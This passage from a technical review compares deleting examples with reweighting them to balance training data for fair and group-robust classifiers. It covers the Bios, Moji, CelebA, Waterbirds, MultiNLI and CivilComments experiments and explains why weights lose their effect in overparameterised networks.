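Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, work out this trade-off exactly for a simple case. They consider a linear regression in which two groups share the same slopes but have different intercepts, a₁ and a₀. Let p be the share of the total weight given to group 1. The expected squared error then has a bias term, which is smallest when p equals the target share, and a variance term, which is smallest when p equals the group's share of the training data. The variance term is σ²(d + 1)/n_eff, where d is the number of features and σ² is now the variance of the noise in the outcome. The best share is approximately

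p* = (p_target + η × p_train) / (1 + η),

where η = σ²(d + 1) / [n (a₁ − a₀)² p_train (1 − p_train)].

Suppose group 1 makes up 20% of 1,000 people and the target is 50%. With 200 features, a noise variance of 1 and an intercept difference of 1, the best share for group 1 after weighting is about 33%. Each member of group 1 should get a weight of 1.67 instead of the 2.5 that would balance the groups. With 100,000 people, the best share is 49.6%, so the standard weights are almost right. If the groups had the same intercept, there would be no bias to correct, and it would be best to leave the data unchanged.

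Real classifiers have no such formula, so Holstege and colleagues learn the weights. They set aside part of the training data, then repeatedly fit the model with the current weights and adjust those weights to lower the balanced loss on the data set aside. The method can also tune deletion by learning what fraction of each group to keep.

In tests with five existing methods on three datasets, where only the last layer of a neural network was retrained, learned weights gave a statistically significant improvement at the 10% level in 12 of the 15 cases. Only five gains exceeded one percentage point, and the largest was 5.6 points. On the celebrity photographs, the benefit was greatest with about a tenth of the data and smaller with a twentieth, probably because too few examples remained to learn the weights from. Setting data aside to choose weights is therefore least reliable when data is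 scarce, which is also when the choice of weights matters most.

### From a fixed model to a trained one

The variance of a fixed model's loss doesn't determine which method trains the better model. Training searches through many models, and an error in the estimated loss matters only if it changes which model is chosen. *CRISP* (2026), which presents a method for selecting small training samples from large tables, states that its weights are meant to recover the full dataset's loss for fixed model parameters, but that this does not imply that training on the sample produces the same model.

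The variance argument carries over to trained models in one case. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) analysed a linear classifier trained with squared loss to separate two classes of unequal size. They modelled each class as a round, normally distributed cloud of points. When the weight equalises the two classes' error rates, the error depends on the data only through d/n_eff, the number of features divided by the effective sample size. After deletion, the same formula holds with d/(2 × n_min) in place of d/n_eff.

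For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 200 of them from the minority class, and each example has 200 features. Weighting gives an effective sample size of 640, while deletion leaves 400 examples. When the class centres are four standard deviations apart, the formula gives an error of 5.5% with weighting and 9.1% after deletion.

That result requires a larger weight than usual. There are four majority examples for each minority one, so inverse frequency would give a weight of 4, but equal error rates require a weight of 7. Once the number of features reaches twice the minority count, no weight can equalise the errors.

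By contrast, Holstege and colleagues' formula gives weaker weights than usual, but the two analyses have different objectives. One minimises average squared error over both groups, and the other minimises the error of the worse-off class. The stronger weight may be needed because a model with many features fits the few heavily weighted examples closely, which shrinks their remaining errors and so their influence on the boundary. In both analyses, inverse-frequency weights are exactly right only when data are plentiful relative to the number of features.

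Extra majority data can also do harm. A maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. The largest of 480 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 for 60 draws. A larger group is therefore likely to have examples closer to the boundary by chance, which pushes the boundary towards the smaller group. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses such classifiers. Deleting majority examples can help them by making the extremes of the two groups comparable, an effect that effective sample size does not measure.

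Balancing can reduce a trained model's variance, even though the effective size calculated earlier is always largest for unbalanced data, where every example counts equally. *Asymptotic Normality of Infinite Centered Random Forests* (2025) proves that, when one class is very rare, a simplified random forest has lower variance if it learns from rebalanced data and then corrects its predictions for the rebalancing.

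### When the scarce group sets the limit

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask whether any algorithm could do much better than deletion, which they call undersampling. They measure excess risk, which is how much a classifier's error exceeds the best possible classifier's on a test population split equally between majority and minority. A minimax result concerns the algorithm with the lowest worst-case excess risk. "Nonparametric" means the true pattern can have any shape as long as it changes gradually. For simplicity, they give each example a single feature between 0 and 1.

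They first consider imbalance between classes and prove that every algorithm has a worst-case excess risk of at least 1/(600 × n_min^(1/3)), where n_min is the number of minority examples. This bound does not depend on the number of majority examples. With unlimited majority data, an algorithm would know exactly how common the majority class is at each feature value, but it would still have to guess whether the minority class is more common there.

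A simple procedure matches this rate. It deletes majority examples until the classes are equal in size, divides the feature's range into bins, and predicts the more common class in each bin. Its excess risk is at most a constant divided by n_min^(1/3), so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The second case is imbalance between groups, and here the answer depends on how much the groups overlap. Overlap is 1 when both groups have the same distribution of features and 0 when they share no feature values. Writing τ for the overlap, the lower bound is

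1 / (200 × [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj × τ]^(1/3)).

When the overlap τ is far below n_min/n_maj, the majority term is negligible and deletion is again optimal up to a constant. When τ is far above that ratio, majority examples could help, but the guarantee for deletion does not improve. With 100 majority examples for each minority one and an overlap of 0.5, the lower bound is about a third of its value at zero overlap. A better algorithm than deletion may therefore exist, but the bound does not prove that reweighting is one.

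This is difficult to apply to a dataset like Bios. The second case assumes that the same features imply the same class probabilities in both groups, but in Bios a phrase that indicates "surgeon" for a man may still leave "nurse" more likely for a woman. Including gender among the features restores the assumption but reduces the overlap to zero. The pessimistic bound then applies, because the worst case includes data in which men's biographies don't help classify women's. Real biographies share most of their vocabulary across genders, so an algorithm that exploits this might do better than the bound.

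The minimax result is consistent with the variance arithmetic because it ignores constant factors, and under joint balance weighting's effective sample size is at most K times that of downsampling. If excess risk falls with the cube root of the sample size, the employer's 2.3-fold advantage reduces it by a factor of only 1.3. Both analyses also imply that extra minority examples usually help far more than extra majority ones.

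An experiment by Chatterji and colleagues supports that conclusion. They trained neural networks with a weighted loss to tell cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 cat photographs and 500 dog photographs. Adding only dog photographs raised accuracy by about six percentage points, while adding only cat photographs raised it little or not at all and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original five-to-one ratio raised accuracy less than two points more than adding dog photographs alone.

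They also collected published results in which deletion did surprisingly well. On the celebrity photographs, a model trained after deleting 97% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best method. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, deletion reached 68.9% and the best method 78.0%. The share of data deleted therefore does not reliably predict how much accuracy is lost.

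### Averaging several subsamples

An engineer can recover much of what deletion loses by repeating it with different random subsamples and averaging the resulting models. In estimates of a fixed model's loss, averaging reduces the variance from the random choice of which examples to keep, but not the variance from the original data. With ten subsamples of 240 people, the employer's effective size under joint balance would rise from 240 to 488. With more subsamples, it would approach the 551 that weighting gives.

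Takahashi's *A replica analysis of under-bagging* (2024) studied this procedure for trained linear classifiers. It used a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but the results closely matched simulations. A classifier trained on a single subsample did not improve with extra majority data. Averaging classifiers trained on many subsamples gave results that kept improving as the majority grew, and it performed about as well as weighting with carefully tuned weights. The standard inverse-frequency weights did far worse when the minority was small and the imbalance large.

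Takahashi found the same pattern in a small test on photographs of clothing, with 50 T-shirts and up to 3,000 shirts. The best weight for the shirts was several orders of magnitude below the standard one. Averaging doesn't require finding such a weight, since each subsample is already balanced.

The drawback is training time, which grows in proportion to the number of subsamples. Ten models with 240 people each would process 2,400 records per pass, compared with 1,000 for weighting. Using a single subsample takes the least time, but training time can fall by less than the amount of data does. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues report that deletion removed six-sevenths of the biographies in Bios but cut training only to about 70% of the original 16 minutes.

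The choice of method can also depend on the size of the dataset. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses weights on two small image datasets, one with 4,795 training examples, because deletion would leave only about a hundred examples in each balanced subset. On the 162,770 celebrity photographs, it uses deletion because enough examples remain for stable training, whereas the very large weights needed to balance the data made training unstable.

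## Which method does better on text classification?

Weighting has the larger effective sample size on Bios whichever target the engineer chooses, but it has not always produced the better classifier. Two studies compare the methods directly on text. In *Balancing out Bias*, weighting did better under joint balance, while downsampling did better under conditional balance. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, reweighting was among the best methods on tweets with unequal classes and downsampling fell behind on biographies, but the two methods had different targets. In newer experiments with fine-tuned language models, where both methods had the same target, weighting has been less stable.

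### Deletion and weighting on Bios

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict occupations from biographies. BERT, a language model from Google, first turned each biography into 768 numbers, and training changed only the small network. The team balanced the training data towards three targets, by downsampling and by reweighting, and averaged five runs of each combination. The test data kept the original mix of occupations and genders. The gap in the table is the root-mean-square true positive rate gap, and the last column combines accuracy and gap as explained below.

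| Target | Method | Accuracy | Gap | Distance to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.3% | 16.0 | 0.093 |
| Equal groups overall | Weighting | 82.3% | 15.6 | 0.089 |
| Equal groups overall | Deletion | 82.1% | 15.9 | 0.092 |
| Conditional balance | Weighting | 75.7% | 13.9 | 0.107 |
| Conditional balance | Deletion | 79.4% | 9.7 | 0.043 |
| Joint balance | Weighting | 74.7% | 7.4 | 0.092 |
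| Joint balance | Deletion | 66.1% | 10.9 | 0.200 |

Weighting did better under joint balance, with accuracy 8.6 points higher than deletion and a gap 3.5 points smaller, but deletion did better under conditional balance, with accuracy 3.7 points higher and a gap 4.2 points smaller. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.3 points for accuracy and 0.6 for the gap, too small to explain the reversal. Equalising the overall sizes of the groups changed little because they were already nearly equal.

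Han and colleagues conclude that deletion gives lower accuracy than weighting because it leaves less data. Their results support this for joint balance, where deletion leaves about 5,000 biographies, but contradict it for conditional balance, where about 37,000 remain. The variance argument also fails for conditional balance, where deletion produced the better classifier even though weighting had more than five times the effective sample size.

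### Distance to the optimum

A method can raise accuracy and widen the gap at the same time, so Han and colleagues rank methods by a single number, the distance to the optimum. They define fairness F as one minus the gap, divide accuracy A and fairness by the best values that any method in the comparison reached, and measure how far the result lies from a perfect score on both:

d = √[(1 − A/A_best)² + (1 − F/F_best)²].

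The best accuracy in the table is 82.3% and the best fairness is 92.6%. Deletion to conditional balance reaches 96.5% of the best accuracy and 97.5% of the best fairness, which gives a distance of 0.043 (lower is better).

Dividing by the best values makes a method's score depend on its competitors. The untreated model scores 0.093 here but 0.110 in another table of the same paper, which includes a method with a smaller gap. *FairLib* and *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* skip the division and measure the distance from 100% accuracy and a gap of zero, which can change the ranking. With the division, weighting to joint balance (0.092) almost ties with the untreated model (0.093), even though weighting loses 7.6 points of accuracy and the untreated model has more than twice the gap. Without the division, the untreated model is clearly ahead, at 0.239 against 0.264. Deletion to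 conditional balance comes first on both scales, but its lead over the untreated model shrinks to 0.011 without the division.

The gap between the two methods also weakens the paper's case for conditional balance. Han and colleagues compare three targets, using deletion for conditional balance and weighting for the other two, and conditional balance performs much better than the others. If they had used weighting for all three, conditional balance would have come last, behind even the untreated model.

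### Possible reasons for the reversal

Deletion may have an advantage only when enough data remain. Removing majority examples can help some trained classifiers, as the analysis of maximum-margin classifiers showed. But under joint balance, deletion leaves only 176 biographies per occupation, very few for a network with 768 inputs, and this shortage could outweigh any benefit.

This would not explain why weighting did so badly under conditional balance. That target keeps the occupations at their original frequencies, which match the test data, and its largest weight is only 7, compared with 52 under joint balance. Yet the two weighted models had nearly the same accuracy, 75.7% and 74.7%. The way the team trained or selected the weighted models may have lowered the accuracy of both.

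One possible cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The paper's appendix gives a rate of 0.001 for deletion on Bios and 0.00003 for weighting. A network trained at the lower rate may stop before it has learned all it could. But the appendix lists only one rate for each method, and weighting to equalise the groups overall reached 82.3%. If that model also used the lower rate, the rate alone cannot be the cause.

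Model selection is another possible explanation. The team tried many settings and, among the models whose accuracy exceeded a floor, kept the one with the smallest gap on a separate development set. For weighting on Bios, the floor was 73.7%, so the team could select a much less accurate model for a slightly smaller gap. The measured gap is also noisy. If the development set has the same proportions as the training data, it contains about 14 female rappers, and classifying one more of them correctly raises their true positive rate by seven points. A model could therefore have a small gap on that set by luck and a wider one on the test data.

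Later results from the same group suggest that tuning matters a great deal. In *FairLib*, Han and colleagues repeated the Bios experiment with what they describe as better-designed tuning and selection. Training with the equal opportunity target, which amounts to conditional balance on Bios, reached 83.8% accuracy and a gap of 9.5, compared with 82.3% and 14.9 for the untreated model. Its accuracy was 4.4 points higher than the earlier deletion result and 8.1 points higher than the earlier weighting result. But they give one figure for balanced training, not separate figures for deletion and weighting, so the reversal remains unexplained. Explaining it would require tuning both methods over the same settings, with the same accuracy floor, and comparing their gaps at equal accuracy.

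### Moji: the same target for both methods

The other dataset in these studies is Moji, the collection of tweets in African American and Standard American English in which dialect is associated with mood. It has 100,000 training tweets and 8,000 test tweets. The mood labels come from emoji, which the creators removed from the text. The group labels come from the language of each tweet, not self-reports. DeepMoji, a frozen model pretrained on 1.2 billion tweets, turns each Moji tweet into 2,304 numbers.

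Moji gives a cleaner comparison because its classes are equal in size, so both methods have the same target. Deletion leaves 40,000 tweets, and weighting has an effective sample size of 64,000. Han and colleagues compared the two methods alone and in combination with other techniques:

- **Overshooting** makes African American English 40% of the happy tweets instead of 50%.
- **Group-specific layers** give each group its own part of the network.
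- **Adversarial training** penalises the network when helper networks can guess the group from its internal representation.
- **Null-space projection** removes the directions in that representation that reveal the group.

The last row comes from *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*.

| Setting | Deletion: accuracy | Deletion: gap | Weighting: accuracy | Weighting: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
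| Balancing alone | 71.9% | 23.2 | 74.0% | 21.5 |
| Overshooting | 71.7% | 11.8 | 74.5% | 11.3 |
| With group-specific layers | 72.5% | 16.3 | 74.9% | 13.8 |
| With adversarial training | 72.2% | 14.3 | 74.6% | 18.9 |
| With null-space projection | 72.1% | 18.4 | 72.3% | 15.7 |
| Balancing alone, later study | 75.9% | 13.1 | 76.0% | 13.8 |

In *Balancing out Bias*, weighting was more accurate than deletion in all five settings and had the smaller gap in four, as the variance argument predicts. In the later study, the methods tied. Deletion's accuracy rose by four points and its gap fell by ten, although it left the same number of tweets for training.

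The learning rate is again a plausible reason. *Balancing out Bias* used a rate of 0.00001 for deletion on Moji, a tenth of the rate for weighting. The later study used 0.003 for both. Weighting's earlier advantage may therefore have come largely from tuning. A 1.6-fold difference in effective sample size may also matter little when 40,000 examples remain.

Balancing raised accuracy on Moji above the untreated baseline (71.6% in the earlier study and 72.5% in the later one), but lowered it on Bios in the original experiments. Much of the difference comes from the test data. The Moji test set has equal numbers of examples for all four combinations of dialect and mood, so dialect doesn't help a classifier predict mood. In the Bios test set, women are still more likely to be nurses than surgeons, so a classifier that stops using gender loses useful information.

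Deletion's one consistent practical advantage is faster training. An appendix to *Balancing out Bias* reports that training with deletion took half as long as training the untreated model on Moji and 30% as long on Bios, although the main results give 70% for the same Bios model. Weighting saved no time on either dataset.

### Changing the amount of imbalance

*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* tests eight ways of reducing bias on training sets with different kinds of imbalance, while keeping the test data fixed. Han and colleagues again trained a small network on frozen text representations, this time with the same learning rate for every method, and selected models by the version of distance to the optimum without the division. On Moji, they varied the imbalance in four ways:

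1. With equal classes, they varied the share of happy tweets in African American English from 20% to 80%. Most methods, including downsampling and reweighting, performed about equally well throughout.
2. With no association between mood and dialect, they varied the share of happy tweets from 20% to 80%. Reweighting was one of the two best methods.
3. With 90% happy tweets, they varied the association. The same two methods had the best accuracy and distance, though downsampling was about as stable in fairness.
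4. With a strong association, they varied the share of happy tweets from 10% to 90%. The same two methods were again the best.

Reweighting therefore seems to work better than downsampling when classes are unequal. But in this study only reweighting equalises the classes, because it is used to achieve joint balance, while downsampling is used to achieve conditional balance. The Moji test set also has equal classes, so reweighting matches its class ratio.

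For example, suppose a tweet contains words that are four times as common in sad tweets as in happy ones. A classifier trained on equal numbers of happy and sad tweets gives odds of 4 to 1 for "sad" and is correct in most such cases. If 90% of the training tweets are happy, the odds for "sad" become 4 to 9, and the classifier predicts "happy". Downsampling to conditional balance would leave that 90% unchanged.

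The confound is clearest when mood and dialect are not associated. The groups are already equal within each class, so downsampling deletes nothing and leaves the training set unchanged. Any advantage for reweighting in that experiment comes from balancing the classes and is not evidence about whether deleting examples is worse than weighting them.

The other top method on Moji supports this explanation. It adds a penalty during training when the loss in any cell differs from the overall loss, which pushes the network to do equally well on both classes and both groups. The study also includes a second version, which uses the same kind of penalty and differs mainly in comparing groups only within each class. When the classes were unequal, only the first version, which accounts for class imbalance, stayed among the best methods. On Bios, where the test data keep their unequal classes, the second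 version did better than the first when the team varied only the association between gender and occupation. Han and colleagues attribute the first version's worse result to its extra attention to class imbalance.

On Bios, downsampling did worse than the other methods, which performed similarly when only the association varied. The confound should have helped downsampling here, because conditional balance preserves the occupation frequencies of the test data. The most likely reason is a lack of data, as Han and colleagues suggest. They used 30,000 training biographies instead of 257,000. With the original proportions, downsampling would leave about 4,300, compared with 37,000 in *Balancing out Bias*, where it did well. The two studies are compatible if downsampling harms accuracy only when few examples remain.

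The team built these training sets by drawing examples with replacement, which also limits the comparison. At full joint balance, each cell would need about 536 biographies, so each of the 88 female rappers would appear about six times. Such a dataset looks balanced before either method is applied, but it has no more variety among female rappers than the original.

Frozen representations limit both studies. Deletion and weighting could change how the small network used BERT's output, but not which features of a biography that output captured. In *Balancing out Bias*, averaging BERT's output over all the words raised accuracy by 1.4 points and narrowed the gap by 2.4 points compared with using a single summary position, as the later study did. The size of the small network seems to matter less than how BERT's output is extracted. On Moji, increasing the network from about 0.8 million to 2.9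 million parameters barely changed the accuracy of balanced training and narrowed the gap by only 0.6 points.

### Fine-tuned and prompted language models

Researchers still use both datasets, and *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) uses the same splits of Bios and Moji. But no later study appears to have repeated the full comparison of targets and methods on Bios. Kher and colleagues and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* only prompt existing models, so they have no task-specific training set to downsample or reweight. Without that training, Llama-3.1 was right on only 72.4% of a reduced version of Bios, whereas the small network on frozen BERT reached 82.3% on the full test set without any balancing.

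In the closest extension, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the whole BERT language model on two other text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. CivilComments contains about 269,000 online comments, labelled toxic or neutral and grouped by whether they mention an identity such as race, gender or religion. They used three methods to reach joint balance, where all cells count equally: deleting examples, sampling rare cells more often, and weighting.

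Weighting did worst, with worst-group accuracy falling sharply during training on both datasets. Deletion caused no such collapse, and sampling rare cells more often caused one on CivilComments but not on MultiNLI. But in plots of average accuracy during training, deletion trailed the other strategies because it had less data. On Bios, by contrast, weighting beat deletion on both accuracy and the gap under joint balancing. Cell size could contribute to this difference, since Bios has 56 cells and deletion leaves only 88 biographies in each, whereas the smallest CivilComments cell holds 12,731 comments.

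The length of training matters too. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found a similar collapse on CivilComments when they equalised only the classes. They deliberately trained for longer than usual, and note that well-tuned early stopping appears to reduce the problem. The method that did best on that dataset combined the two approaches, deleting some of the larger class and then sampling the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference.

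Hill and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of a fine-tuned network, using data the network had not seen. This avoided the collapse they saw when they balanced the classes while training the whole network. Han and colleagues similarly trained a small network on top of frozen BERT, so their studies may make weighting look safer than it is when an engineer fine-tunes the full model.

Last-layer retraining is now a common way to balance text classifiers. Its best-known version, deep feature reweighting, usually works by deleting examples, despite its name. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use it without human group labels. They generate a list of surface patterns, such as the word "never", with a language model, then test which ones the classifier relies on. They delete examples until the groups defined by each pattern are equal in size. On CivilComments, this matched the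 70.1% worst-group accuracy that deep feature reweighting reaches with hand-labelled groups.

Weighting can still do slightly better in this setting if the weights are not simply inverse frequencies. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that learns a weight for each example. Its worst-group accuracy across four datasets was on average 1.0 point higher than that of deep feature reweighting. It also had the best results of the methods compared on both text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

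## Why can reweighting fail in large neural networks?

Weighting affects a model by changing how much each error adds to the training loss. An overparameterised model is large enough to fit every training example without error. If it trains for long enough, the weights have little influence on the final model, whereas deleting examples still changes the data it fits. This helps to explain why weighting was less stable in fine-tuned language models than in small networks. Engineers can restore much of the effect of weights by stopping training early, penalising large parameters, changing the loss or retraining only the last layer.

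### Why the weights stop mattering

Some losses, such as squared error, can reach exactly zero. A model that fits every example perfectly has zero loss on each one, and multiplying those losses by weights still gives zero. Every perfect fit is therefore optimal under any set of positive weights.

The logarithmic loss that most classifiers use never quite reaches zero, even when a linear classifier separates the two classes completely. Doubling all the classifier's parameters makes its predictions more confident and lowers the loss without moving its boundary. The parameters therefore keep growing during training, and the examples nearest the boundary eventually account for almost all the remaining loss. The boundary approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which depends only on those nearest examples.

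Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why weights cannot change this limit in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* An example with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of it. The copies sit exactly where the original does, so the examples nearest the boundary and the maximum-margin boundary itself stay the same. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) provide the formal theory, which also covers some non-linear networks, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

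For example, suppose an employer's model uses a single test score. Eight rejected applicants scored 10, 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 60, and two accepted applicants scored 80 and 90. The maximum-margin cut-off is 70, halfway between 60 and 80. Giving each accepted applicant a weight of 4 equalises the classes but leaves the cut-off at 70. Deleting six rejected applicants at random also equalises the classes, and it lowers the cut-off unless the applicant who scored 60 remains, which happens in only 7 of the 28 possible pairs. The average cut-off across all pairs is about 63, so suitable applicants who score just below 70 are more likely to be accepted.

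The same example shows how the effect of a weight fades. Let s be the model's steepness, which is how much one extra point on the test raises the log-odds of acceptance. If only the two applicants nearest the boundary matter, a weight of k on the accepted class puts the cut-off at about

70 − ln(k) / (2s).

A weight of 4 lowers the cut-off by 1.4 points when the steepness is 0.5, but by only 0.14 points when the steepness is 5. Lowering the cut-off by 5 points would take a weight of about 150 at the lower steepness and about 5 × 10²¹ at the higher one. Since the steepness keeps growing during training, any fixed weight eventually has almost no effect on the cut-off.

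### How quickly the effect fades

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this fading in real networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test photograph. Networks with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure is slightly inflated because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks.

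Mislabelling 5% of the training photographs made little difference, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. But deleting photographs from one class clearly shifted the predictions towards the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas engineers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Weights can therefore still have a substantial effect when an engineer stops training at the usual point. The theory describes the limit that training eventually approaches, and much of the disagreement between experiments comes from how close each one got to it.

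### Why larger networks can do worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured the harm to rare groups in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained networks of different widths on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are the smallest group, and weighted each photograph by the inverse of its group's frequency.

The narrowest network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group error on the test photographs was 25.6%. Wider networks fitted every training photograph and made fewer errors on average, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures described below. A small model's worst-group error was 26.6%, while the models that fitted all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

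With downsampling, larger networks had lower worst-group error, the reverse of what happened with reweighting. A large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA photographs, with equal numbers from each group, had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, close to the 11.3% average error of a narrow network trained on all the photographs with reweighting.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many examples a model has to memorise. Memorising an example means fitting it through incidental details, such as random noise in the image, that don't help to classify anything else. For example, suppose that:

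- In 900 of 1,000 training examples, a shortcut such as gender points to the correct class, and in the other 100 it points to the wrong one.
- A feature that truly indicates the class is noisier, and gives the wrong answer for 16% of examples in every group.

A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise 100 examples to fit all the training data, while one that uses the true feature has to memorise 160. Each memorised example requires larger parameters, and training tends towards the perfect fit with the smallest parameters, so it favours the shortcut, which fails on new members of the rare group. Reweighting does not change how many examples either model has to memorise, whereas deleting 800 of the 900 common examples reduces the number to 32 for the true feature and leaves it at 100 for the shortcut.

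Simulations supported this account. Larger models did worse on the rare groups only when those groups were small enough and the shortcut was informative enough. When all the groups were equal in size, or the team replaced the shortcut with noise, larger models did better. The team also proved that, in a simplified linear setting, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, while a small weighted model can stay below one-quarter. The proof requires the shortcut to hold for an extreme share of the training data, more than 99.9%, but the simulations showed the same pattern at 90%. The account also assumes that models learn the shortcut because it is less noisy. Sagawa and colleagues note that models might learn a shortcut for other reasons, such as its simplicity.

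*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* offers a second explanation. A larger class's extreme examples push the maximum-margin boundary towards the smaller class. When the classes are equal in size but the groups within them are not, the extreme examples tilt the boundary, so the classifier relies on the shortcut. Both effects depend on how the features are distributed. Deleting data helps if the features follow a bell curve, because a larger sample then reaches further from the average. It gains nothing if they are spread evenly between fixed limits, since even a small sample comes close to those limits.

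The paper's experiments fit this explanation but don't rule out others. Retraining the last layer of a network on balanced subsets raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were almost as large when the last layer received only four summary features, and the most important of these had long tails on Waterbirds. But the paper compared this retraining with ordinary training, so the results don't show that downsampling works better than reweighting in the last layer.

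### Results on four benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues compared downsampling with a form of reweighting on four standard datasets. In each dataset, the shortcut is an attribute associated with the class.

| Dataset | Classes | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest cell | Left after balancing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 5,548 |
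| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 224 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neutral | Negation in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 9,126 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of an identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity | 50,924 |

Waterbirds is artificial. Its creators cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. (The counts that Idrissi and colleagues print for this dataset appear to have the two kinds of bird swapped.)

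The team tested deletion and reweighting with two targets, equal classes and equal cells. Equalizing classes needs no group labels in the training data. Their "reweighting" changes sampling probabilities, not losses, so "weighted sampling" is a more precise name. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network or BERT with 50 random combinations of settings for each method, and kept the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The last row of the table shows group DRO, which keeps shifting weight during training towards whichever cells have the highest loss.

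| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal classes, deletion | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Equal classes, weighted sampling | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Equal cells, deletion | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Equal cells, weighted sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
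| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

With equal cells, deletion and weighted sampling effectively tied, at 78.8% and 78.4%. The MultiNLI results suggest that a difference this small could be noise. MultiNLI's three classes are already almost equal in size, so deleting examples to equalise them removes only about 0.1% of the data, yet the result is 2.7 points below ordinary training.

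Deletion took a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 33 for weighted sampling, and depended less on careful tuning. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison using only models trained to the end with a weak penalty on large parameters. Weighted sampling fell 12 points to 66.4%, while deletion fell 1.5 points to 77.3%. Ordinary training fell 9.4 points to 64.1%, only 2.3 points below weighted sampling.

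Deletion alone doesn't explain this stability, because deleting examples to equalise only the classes lost 8.5 points in the same test. Equalising only the classes can leave most of the association between class and attribute in place. Equalising the cells removes that association, so relying on the shortcut no longer reduces the model's need to memorise examples.

Weighted sampling can also depend heavily on early stopping. On Waterbirds, its best run stopped after 3 of 360 epochs and used the strongest penalty available, while the best deletion run lasted 175 epochs. The difference was much smaller on the other datasets. On CivilComments, for example, the best runs of both methods stopped after about 3 of 7 epochs.

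Idrissi and colleagues suggest that stopping early makes weighted sampling resemble deletion, because the model has not yet seen all the common examples. They calculate that a three-epoch run on CelebA would include only 44% of the majority examples. But their formula seems to give 44% after one epoch and about 83% after three. By then, each of the 1,387 blond men would have appeared about 88 times. Stopping early probably helps more by limiting how much the model memorises these repeated examples than by leaving out common ones.

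### When deletion backfires

Deletion did worst on CivilComments when Idrissi and colleagues equalised only the classes. Worst-group accuracy fell to 51.2%, compared with 67.5% for weighted sampling with the same target and 61.3% for ordinary training. They suggest that deletion may have removed the few examples of the worst group, but the counts for the four cells in the table don't support this well. Deletion removes 87% of the non-toxic comments, but about 11,600 of those that mention an identity would remain, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

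LaBonte and colleagues give an explanation that fits Waterbirds better. Deleting examples to equalise the classes is risky when the larger class contains a small group. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, but only 184 landbirds are on water, and equalising the classes cuts that group to about 56. In CelebA, the only small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so deletion keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.

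On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues found that class-balanced sampling beat deletion by three points, while LaBonte and colleagues found that deletion was the best way to equalise the classes. The difference probably comes from the length of training. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose the best stopping point. LaBonte and colleagues trained about three times as long as usual on CelebA and did not stop early, and worst-group accuracy collapsed with both weighted sampling and weighted losses. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the rare group within the smaller class, since both methods repeatedly emphasise the same few examples.

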